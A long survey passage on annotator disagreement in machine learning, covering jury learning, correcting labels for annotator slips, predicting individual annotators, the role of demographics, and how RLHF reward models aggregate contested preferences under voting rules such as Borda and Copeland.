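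Gordon and colleagues describe their aim as a fair procedure and do not promise fair outcomes. Who runs the procedure therefore matters a great deal, especially if, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) puts it, jury learning gives annotators authority and doesn't just treat them as sources of evidence. In American courts, neither side picks the jury alone. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) explains that both parties can ask the court to exclude jurors for a stated reason and can strike a limited number without giving one. It cites evidence that the make-up of the randomly selected pool affects conviction rates and that lawyers adapt their strikes to it.

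Gordon and colleagues accept the contrast and suggest that communities could choose juries together. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let the public try alternatives. They liken the resulting debate to a Batson challenge, in which a party objects that the other side struck jurors for an impermissible reason, such as race. But a company could use the method without following these recommendations.

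Publishing the final jury would also not show how the developer chose it. A developer who dislikes a verdict can use a counterfactual search to find which seat to change. With a fixed jury, this would be a clumsy way to rig one decision, because the new juror would also affect verdicts on other comments. Conditional juries would make it easier, because the developer could change the seats for just one topic.

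No jury composition is neutral, even when the developer means well. Chen and Lee simulated moderation by repeatedly drawing pools of 20 people from the dataset. For each comment that at least one pool member had rated, a randomly chosen member decided whether to remove it. They measured how much this reduced the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by women and by men. With a mostly male pool that matched Reddit's moderators, the reduction was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. With a pool that matched the US population, it was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men.

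A pool that represented the population still gave Black and LGB (lesbian, gay and bisexual) users the least protection. When a single person decided on each comment, LGB users were worse off than others until they made up about 40% of the pool. When a majority of five decided, with predicted judgements where people had not rated a comment, that figure rose to about 70%. Under the same majority rule, Black users were worse off than White users until about 60% of the pool was Black. Chen and Lee recommend jury learning to address this, but at those proportions a small part of the population could outvote everyone else. A developer therefore has to decide whether it is fairer to assign jury seats in proportion to the population or to protect groups equally.

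### Do demographic seats stand for views?

Reserving a seat for a Black juror helps a developer only if it adds views that would otherwise be missing. In Gordon and colleagues' test, group information reduced the error by 0.09, and adding individual identities reduced it by another 0.20. Most of the improvement therefore came from differences between individuals that the recorded traits did not capture.

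Other research is divided on how much traits help. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Orlikowski and colleagues, who gave each demographic group its own layer in a network. This worked no better than ignoring demographics or assigning people to groups at random. But that study used one trait at a time, and the 2026 paper found that richer combinations contributed substantially. That finding favours describing jury seats in detail, although fewer annotators fit a seat with each added trait.

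Attitudes may be a better basis for assigning seats than demographics. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) found that jurors' beliefs about workplace fairness, discrimination and responsibility predicted which way they leaned far better than demographics did. Attitudes also mattered more than race in Sap and colleagues' study of toxicity. A developer could survey annotators' attitudes and assign seats accordingly. However, choosing jurors because they think hate speech is harmful comes close to choosing the verdict. Assigning seats by demographics is less accurate, but it makes the verdict harder to choose in advance.

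Gordon and colleagues recognise the danger of treating a group as if everyone in it thought alike, so they model individuals, draw many different juries, and show the developer how widely each group's members vary. They concede that a single verdict can still hide this variation. If half of a group would rate a comment 0 and the other half 2, giving them seats has the same average effect on the verdict as giving seats to people who would all rate it 1, so the developer would have to look beyond the verdict to see the split.

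### What a simulated juror lacks

A jury-learning verdict is closer to a poll than to the decision of a real jury, whose members talk before they decide, because the model predicts each juror's rating separately. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) notes that its online participants could not deliberate and that this may have changed their conclusions. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, annotators withdrew some of their labels after reading one another's reasons.

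Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only two features of juries, a group that votes and a way to select its members. They also point out that deliberation can make groups more extreme. Gordon told VentureBeat that the team was considering jurors who could give reasons for their decisions. Those reasons would also be predictions, unless the platform asked the annotators for them.

Simulated jurors also cannot refuse to serve. Someone who agrees to rate 20 comments has not necessarily agreed to have a model of their opinions used to judge other people's posts for years, possibly after they have changed their mind. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that simulated publics can replace consultation and consent, especially when asking real people would be slower, more expensive or more likely to meet resistance. A platform with a convincing panel of simulated Black users might see less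 need to consult its actual Black users.

Gordon and colleagues discuss privacy, but do not discuss at length whether annotators consent to being simulated. A diverse jury may require sensitive information about jurors, such as their sexual orientation, which an attacker might link to a real person. They suggest warning annotators about this risk and looking into differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. These precautions conflict with their proposal to open the jury interface to the public, because the interface displays each juror's background and past labels. A public version would have to hide some of this information, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the simulated jurors resemble the real people.

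Gordon and colleagues also recommend that people from the affected groups help audit the models and insist that the organisation remains responsible for the decisions. In the paper's fictional example, the founder of a news-sharing site first runs the jury privately and compares its verdicts with the community's views. Even after the community comes to trust the jury, the site uses it only to help decide which comments human moderators should look at first.

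## How well can individual annotators be predicted?

Developers usually test a classifier against majority labels, so it can get a perfect score even when many annotators disagree with it. In the running example, a classifier that labels comments A and B toxic and C harmless matches all three majority labels and every label from annotators 1, 2 and 3. But it matches only one of the three labels from each of annotators 4 and 5, which brings its total to 11 of the 15 individual labels.

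Developers often score toxicity classifiers by ROC AUC, the measure Chen and Lee used. Here it is the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier above scores 1 against the majority labels, but only 0.7 if every individual label counts as a separate example, because it matches eight of the ten "toxic" labels and three of the five "not toxic" ones.

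### Removing inconsistency from the labels

Scoring a classifier against every label is too harsh if some labels are slips. A year before *Jury Learning*, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to remove the slips first. It compares the classifier with each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

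The method starts from how often people change their minds. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability f each time, they will answer the same yes-or-no question differently on two occasions with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives:

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, each judged by four to ten people. The dataset includes about 100,000 repeat labels. They sorted the comments into 20 bands by the share of "toxic" labels and calculated f for each band. In the band where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", annotators changed their answer 29.1% of the time, so f was 0.176.

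The next step corrects the observed share of "toxic" labels, s. Slips turn some "toxic" labels into "not toxic" ones and the reverse, so the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" is:

s* = (s − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment like B, this gives (0.6 − 0.176) / 0.648 = 0.65. Slips made the vote look slightly closer than it was, but about a third of the annotators still consider the comment harmless. If the formula gives a negative share, the method sets it to zero. The researchers then draw ten labels per comment at random from the corrected shares and score the classifier against those labels.

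When one annotator in ten disagrees with the rest about a comment, the correction shrinks that minority by the same amount whether the annotator holds a steady minority view or made a mistake, because f is an average for a whole band.

The table shows how a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label would score on five tasks. It would score perfectly on all five if evaluated against majority labels.

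| Task | Scored against every label | Scored after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments (ROC AUC) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in context (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The paper's best-known result, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73 on toxicity, compares two different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published score against majority labels, and the 0.73 is the imaginary classifier's score. But Gordon and colleagues also tested a real neural network, and its score fell by about as much, from 0.973 to 0.726. The network identified 83% of the comments with a "toxic" majority label but matched only 50% of individual "toxic" judgements.

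Only classifiers that answer yes or no are limited to 0.73, which Gordon and colleagues treat as the most that any classifier could achieve. A classifier that gives graded scores can rank the comments more finely. In the running example, ranking the comments by their soft labels of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 raises the ROC AUC from 0.7 to 0.8, because A now ranks above B.

The size of the correction is also uncertain. For datasets without repeat labels, the method estimates f from how well a recommender system fits the annotators' answers. On the Jigsaw comments, this gives 0.81 instead of 0.73. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, using that person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction brought accuracy only 27% closer to its value on those primary labels, and ROC AUC 36% closer, which suggests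 that 0.73 is somewhat too low.

Even so, any classifier that gives a single answer for a disputed comment will be wrong for some annotators. A model that predicts each annotator separately could in principle match all fifteen labels.

### The 2025 competition

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition tested how accurate such models are. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, and Leonardelli and colleagues scored the spreads and the individual labels separately. For individual labels, they measured error as the share of wrong answers or, on rating scales, as the average distance from the annotator's rating divided by the scale's length.

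| Dataset | Annotators | Mean training labels per annotator | Always guessing the commonest label | Overall winner | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in nine languages | 506 | 120 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Sarcastic replies | 872 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 400 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Natural language inference | 4 | 361 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, and the runner-up, from Ignatev and colleagues, both used past labels in the prompt. The third-place system, twinhter, had the lowest error on the two datasets with four annotators. It used small BERT-type models that take the text and information about the annotator as input (Nguyen and Dang, 2025, *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*).

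On irony, the best system, Opt-ICL, got 28.9% of individual labels wrong. The baseline, which according to Nguyen and Dang predicted each annotator's most frequent answer, got 31.6% wrong without using the texts. No other system did significantly better than the baseline, and four did significantly worse.

Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that irony was hard because the dataset had so many annotators. With only four, a model trains on hundreds of labels from each person and is more likely to learn their habits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm dataset had even more annotators and fewer labels from each, yet Opt-ICL's error there was a third lower than the baseline's. The scoring may account for some of the difference, since a sarcasm prediction on a six-point scale can improve by getting closer, while an irony prediction is either right or wrong.

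The two small datasets also had the advantage of a written reason for each label, which the others lacked. Opt-ICL's input included the reasons that annotators had given for their past labels. Twinhter's input included the annotator's reason for the label being predicted. Nguyen and Dang describe adding this reason to each text and do not mention leaving it out at test time. If the test items did include reasons, twinhter's task was much easier. For example, an annotator who writes "The companies are different" about two questions has almost told the model that they are not paraphrases.

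Opt-ICL was not given the annotator's reason for the item it was judging, so its error of 0.270 on the inference data is a safer guide than twinhter's 0.124 to how well a model can predict a new judgement. Opt-ICL's error is about a fifth below the baseline, and twinhter's is almost two-thirds below it. Both figures come from only 50 test items.

All three leading systems predicted individual labels first and combined them to get the spread of labels. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding individual annotators improves predictions for the group. But it isn't essential, since PromotionGo ignored who the annotators were and still tied with Opt-ICL for first place on the spread of irony labels. On the irony dataset, Opt-ICL improved on the baseline by 19% for the spread and by 9% for individual labels. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but it seems easier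 to predict how many people will find a reply ironic than which ones.

Stronger language models may narrow the gap. Sorensen and Choi tested different sizes of Gemma 3 without further training. On sarcasm, the average error fell from 0.219 with 1 billion parameters to 0.176 with 27 billion. On irony, it fell less, from 34.1% to 31.2%, and even the largest version barely beat the baseline.

### Annotators who disagree with the rest

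An average score can hide large differences in how well a model predicts different people. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) examined these differences in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, using 15 algorithms and 46 English datasets. The algorithms included simple averages, recommender methods and models with one head per annotator.

For each annotator, Lowmanstone and colleagues calculated how often the others gave a different label. In the running example, the average is 0.33 for annotators 1, 2 and 3, and 0.5 for annotators 4 and 5. They also calculated the share of texts each annotator had left unlabelled. They compared annotators within the same dataset and algorithm so that a hard dataset or a weak algorithm would not distort the result.

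The algorithms did worse on people who disagreed more with others. Squared error, as a share of the squared length of the scale, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a yes-or-no question, that is 2.5 more mistakes per hundred labels if the model always answers yes or no. The result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out each family of algorithms in turn, including those that predict averages, which are bound to fit dissenters badly.

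Having few labels, by contrast, made no significant difference (estimated effect 0.001, confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003). This is surprising because Mokhberian and colleagues found that models with a head per annotator struggle with people who have labelled little. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that predictions for people who withhold data are unlikely to be much less accurate, although they acknowledge that a correlation cannot confirm this.

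Comparing people who have many labels with people who have few also doesn't show what would happen if the same person had fewer labels. Sorensen and Choi came closer to testing this when they cut the past labels in Opt-ICL's prompt from an average of 29 to one. Its error on sarcasm rose from 0.156 to 0.185, so a person's own labels do help, at least for systems of this kind.

The result for dissenters has two possible explanations. The algorithms may pull predictions for unusual people towards the average, as partial pooling does. Or some of these people may have answered carelessly, in which case no model could predict them well. The disagreement score doesn't distinguish careless workers from consistent dissenters, so we can't tell from the study how much each explanation contributes.

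Asking annotators some questions twice would help separate the model's errors from the annotators' slips. Suppose a model gets 35% of annotator 4's labels wrong. If annotator 4 changes only 5% of their answers when asked again, the formula above gives a slip rate of under 3%, so most of the errors come from the model. If they change 35% of their answers, they slip about 23% of the time, and even a model that predicted all their primary labels correctly would get about 23% of their recorded labels wrong.

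The first explanation would be a serious problem for methods meant to protect minority views, because a developer who gives annotators 4 and 5 more seats on a jury also makes the verdict depend more on the model's least accurate predictions. Lowmanstone and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction. If the predictions err towards the majority's view, the extra seats will have too little effect. The underestimated group differences that Chen and Lee found would cause the same problem.

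Lowmanstone and colleagues recommend that dataset builders who want accurate models write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably raise the average score, but they might do so by removing the views that a perspectivist wants the model to learn. It would make more sense to report errors separately for the annotators who disagree most, and to recruit more people who share their views.

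### What demographic data adds

If a model predicts unusual annotators poorly, a developer might add their age, gender or ethnicity as inputs. This risks the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would call a comment toxic. A model that predicts "toxic" for every woman and "not toxic" for every man will be right 55% of the time. With equal numbers of men and women, a model without gender as an input would be right 50% of the time, so adding gender improves individual predictions by only five percentage points, even though the groups differ by ten.

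In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help a model that already learns from individual labels. They used 111,780 labels by 5,002 people from the same toxicity dataset as the jury-learning study. Their model had a shared encoder and one head per annotator, and they added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the heads. As a control, they shuffled people between groups while keeping group sizes about the same. If the real groups carried useful information, the model should have predicted labels better with them than with the shuffled groups.

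For gender, the F1 scores were:

| Annotators | Heads only | Heads and real groups | Heads and shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences was significant, and the results were similar for age, education and sexual orientation. The last row is very uncertain because the sample had only 23 non-binary annotators.

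Group information did reduce error in the jury-learning study, but the comparison was with a model given only the text. As Orlikowski and colleagues point out, the study did not test a model given annotators' identities without their groups. Both results make sense if demographics are a weak clue that becomes redundant once the model has a person's own labels.

Sorensen and Choi found that removing demographics from Opt-ICL's prompts raised the error on the irony dataset from 28.9% to 29.5%, a small but statistically significant increase. It made no significant difference on the other three datasets. They note that these results agree with a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, who fine-tuned large language models to predict individuals' labels.

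Demographics did help some other systems. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that came fourth in the competition. Combining demographic factors improved its performance on all four datasets, although a single factor sometimes worked best. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, nationality and ethnicity helped this system most. But in a dataset with four annotators, a few traits may identify each person, so the model could learn the habits of a particular 26-year-old student rather than those of students or 26-year-olds in general.

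Demographic information can also make predictions worse when some of it is missing. On the sarcasm data, Nguyen and Dang predicted the spread slightly less well with annotator information than without it. They attribute this to gaps in the records, which they had filled with default values.

Orlikowski and colleagues used comments on many topics. They expect group layers to help more when the texts are about the groups in the model.

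### Annotators the model has never seen

Demographics should be most useful for people who have not labelled anything yet. Neither the competition nor Lowmanstone and colleagues' experiments tested this, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. But a platform will usually want to predict the views of users who never worked on its dataset.

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) is a test designed for this situation. It separates the people who label the training data from the users whose labels the model has to predict. In the strictest version, the model gets none of the users' labels, though it may be given their demographic traits. In other versions, it also gets a few labels from each user, either during training or in a prompt.

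In the strictest version, demographics clearly helped a fine-tuned RoBERTa model on one of four datasets. Its F1 score for judging the safety of chatbot conversations rose from 0.340 to 0.400. On hate speech it hardly changed (0.688 to 0.691), and on irony and abusive tweets it fell slightly. Even on chatbot safety, using a few labels from each annotator worked better than using demographics, raising the score to 0.434.

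Lo and colleagues also prompted general-purpose language models without training them. One version of the prompt described the user's traits. Another contained five of the user's own labels, chosen because the texts resembled the new one. These are the F1 scores for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Text only | With demographics | With five of the user's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
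| Irony in English | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.546 |
| Hate speech | 0.593 | 0.515 | 0.626 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.355 |
| Abusive tweets about Brexit | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.330 |

Five labels from an annotator did better than demographics on the first three datasets, and adding demographics to the five labels improved the scores by at most 0.011. This does not prove that the model learned about the annotator, because five examples also show it how the task works and roughly how often people answer "yes". The researchers could have tested for this by putting five labels from a different annotator in the prompt and checking whether the predictions got worse.

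The exception is the set of Brexit tweets that three Muslim immigrants and three other people judged. Information about an annotator's group helped both Llama and a second model, Mixtral, as Orlikowski and colleagues would expect when the texts are about the groups. Giving the models five of an annotator's past labels lowered Llama's score but raised Mixtral's from 0.255 to 0.448. The test covers very few new users because there were only six annotators, so one unusual person could have a large effect on the results.

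## What does standard RLHF do with disagreement?

The reward model in standard RLHF gives each response a single score to represent everyone's preferences, rather than predicting what each annotator would choose. When annotators prefer different responses to the same prompt, the scores depend on how the developer pools their labels.

### One contested pair

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone prefers response A to response B depends on the gap between the two scores, d = r(A) − r(B):

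P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a share s of the annotators prefer A, and the developer trains on all their labels. The loss is then the cross-entropy used with soft labels, with σ(d) as the prediction, so it is smallest when σ(d) = s. Solving for d gives:

d = ln(s / (1 − s))

If 60% of annotators prefer A (s = 0.6), the loss is lowest when the reward gap d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer first reduces the pair to its majority label, s becomes 1 and the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−d)), which keeps falling as d grows.

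In practice the gap stays finite, because training ends and because a reward model that cannot distinguish similar pairs learns their average label. But majority voting still widens the gap, as it makes a toxicity classifier overconfident. If 60% of potential annotators would prefer the first response in each of many similar pairs, the gap is 0.41 with one annotator's label per pair, 0.77 when each label is the majority vote of five annotators, and about 1.7 with 25.

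The gap also matters when the developer trains the language model on the scores. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to RLHF, this step usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, each response's new probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β pushes the model harder towards high scores. If A and B were equally likely at first and the gap is 0.41, then with β = 1 the model gives A 60% of the time. With β = 10, the odds of A rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. So even a reward model that captures a 60–40 split exactly can produce a chatbot that answers nearly everyone with A.

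### More than two responses

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that pooling labels over hidden context ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. Here, a response's Borda count is the average chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another candidate response.

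The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to r(A) makes no difference, which requires that:

average over rivals of σ(r(A) − r(rival)) = average over rivals of P(A preferred to rival)

The right-hand side is A's Borda count. If we also count each response as tied with itself, the left-hand side becomes an increasing function of A's score, and this function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

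The ranking can contradict a majority. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to its rivals by | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (over B), 60% (over C) | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% (over A), 100% (over C) | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% (over A), 0% (over B) | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. This outcome is defensible, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40 people. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability and mention the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

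C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Including C puts B ahead of A, even though nobody prefers C to B. The candidates in RLHF are whatever responses a language model happened to generate, often including several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding near-duplicates can substantially change the scores of other responses. Annotators could also exploit the rule. If A's 60 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

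The theorem assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and annotators, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters, which can lead a model to score one response higher even when every annotator prefers the other. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that this can happen with reward models that are linear in fixed features.

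The theorem also assumes that the developer keeps every label. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair first, which produces a different voting rule, Copeland's. It ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two, B one and C none, so merging the labels moves A into first place and changes which response the chatbot learns to give.

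### Strength of preference

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60 people are each 1 unit better off with response A than with response B, and 40 are each 3 units worse off. Choosing A leaves the group 60 units worse off overall (60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60). But if everyone picks the response that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. The labels would be the same if those 40 people were each 300 units worse off.

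Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few students who need them. The researchers prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking does match average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example because users differ far more over the answer that mentions the grants than over the one that leaves them out.

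This assumes people always choose what is better for them. If they instead choose with Bradley-Terry noise, those with little at stake often pick the response that is worse for them, so the comparisons carry some information about the strength of preferences. In the example with 60 and 40 people, 73% of the first group and 5% of the second would choose A, or 46% overall, so A would correctly score lower than B. But this effect soon levels off, and raising the loss from 3 units to 300 only lowers A's share to 44%. If the 60 people gained 3 units each and the 40 lost 10 each, A would win 57% of the comparisons despite an average loss of 2.2 units.

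Counting intensity has its own risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### What the labels can reveal

When a preference pair has only one label, the only evidence of disagreement comes from the labels on similar pairs. If annotators choose the longer of two good answers about half the time, a reward model may learn to score long and short answers equally, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

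Several labels per pair show directly that a pair is contested, though not why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options cannot settle this, however many there are. An even split, for example, has at least three possible explanations:

| What lies behind the even split | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, changes their answer | "No preference", if the form allows it |
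|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but all must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The explanations call for different responses from the developer. Firm camps may be a reason to give people different answers, while wavering may only be a reason to average. Asking the same annotators again separates the camps from the other two cases, and a "no preference" button separates the remaining two. Saravanan and colleagues also give a formula for mixtures of these cases:

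(rate at which two annotators disagree) − (rate at which one annotator changes their answer) = τ / 2

Here τ is the variance of annotators' average answers, with A coded as +1 and B as −1. On a pair that splits 60–40, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 48% of the time. If annotators change their answers 25% of the time when asked again, the difference is 23 percentage points, so just under half of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. The formula assumes that annotators do not repeat a remembered answer.

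If each person judges several related pairs, annotator identifiers can reveal camps without anyone being asked the same question twice. When the people who chose the short answer on one pair also choose it on the next, their disagreement with the others is unlikely to come from wavering. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of methods, those that fit a model by minimising a loss summed over the data, cannot reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people without a record of who gave which label. By contrast, Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in the population, under fairly mild conditions.

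Two annotators may disagree consistently because they understood the instructions differently, not because they hold different values.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and released individual labels that had previously been public only in merged form. Most of the prompts were real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the differences between scores.

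"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every annotator saw a tie or at most a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

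The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have more than one, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example or explanation | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | A gift question answered in 356 words or in 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
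| Aesthetic taste | Two comic poems containing a recipe | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to make an explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | Some annotators miss a mistake or mind it less | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways to punish a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | How to decline a request | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help plan a game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
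| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible | 4% | 4% |

Length, format, taste and complexity make up about half of the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and two-thirds in HelpSteer2. Most of these disagreements look like differences in what readers find useful rather than in their moral views, and a chatbot could deal with many of them by adapting to the user. When a prompt is unclear, it could ask what the user meant. Conflicts of value are more likely among the four causes that involve safety or refusals, which account for 28% of the causes in MultiPref but only 5% in HelpSteer2. Even there, two annotators who choose different refusals may agree that the chatbot should refuse and differ only over the tone of the refusal.

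The frequencies are rough. The researchers developed their list on 100 pairs from each dataset and checked it on 50 more, where they agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 and 0.62). They also had to infer the causes of disagreement. If one response is much longer than the other, length is a plausible explanation even when the real cause was a careless click. The list has no category for annotators' own mistakes ("errors" refers to mistakes in the responses), so the percentages can't show how many of these annotators would have given the same answer if asked again.

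### Reward models on contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training them on each dataset, starting from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and using them to score 500 pairs not used in training. They trained some of the models on merged labels and others on every individual label.

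The models were nearly as decisive about contested pairs as about the rest. One model, which learned to predict HelpSteer2's merged 1-to-5 scores, gave these average gaps between the two responses:

| Annotators' judgements | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.86 |

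The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify contested pairs, using ROC AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. All the models that give a single score, including two large published reward models from 2024, did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.40 to 0.49. A small gap is ambiguous at best, since the smallest gaps in the table belong to pairs that most annotators considered equal.

Training on every label did not help, which is surprising given the formula for d. On MultiPref, it lowered the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on ties. The model's confidence seems to have fallen across the board, without the model learning where people differ. The formula gives the best gap for a pair whose labels were in the training data, or for a group of pairs the model cannot distinguish. For a new pair, the model must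 predict disagreement from the text, and it can express that prediction only through the difference between two scores. Zhang and colleagues got better results with models that predict a spread of scores for each response.

These results come from small or older reward models, and a stronger one might detect contested pairs more easily. But even a perfect Bradley-Terry model would assign a reward gap of zero both to a pair that divides people evenly and to a pair where nobody prefers either response.

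### Labels without a stable preference

This section has so far assumed that annotators had preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the labels. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had no view about (non-attitudes) or formed a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind (constructed preferences). Their other two categories are answers that result from faulty measurement, such as a misread task, and genuine preferences.

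The evidence comes from people who rated the same or very similar items more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of such cases. One participant rated the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

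Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 57% of the inconsistent PRISM ratings to non-attitudes. This figure covers only 44 cases, all selected because ratings of an identical exchange differed widely, so it does not mean that most ratings reflect non-attitudes. The ratings are also numerical, and someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 might still choose reliably between two greetings shown side by side. The researchers accept that comparisons can be the more direct task.

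Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency did not cancel out as random noise would. This may be partly because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and because removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes. The filter also favours one side of a real disagreement, since it removes more of the people who found the prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

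They expect critics to blame inattention, and reply that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Another objection is that a statistical model with separate error rates for each annotator could account for the inconsistencies. They answer that an empty response and a response that depends on wording need different treatment. A developer should discard the first but might learn something from the second by fixing the wording. This matters a great deal for personalised reward models, because a model fitted to someone's non-attitudes would be tailored to preferences the person doesn't have.

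### Two acceptable answers

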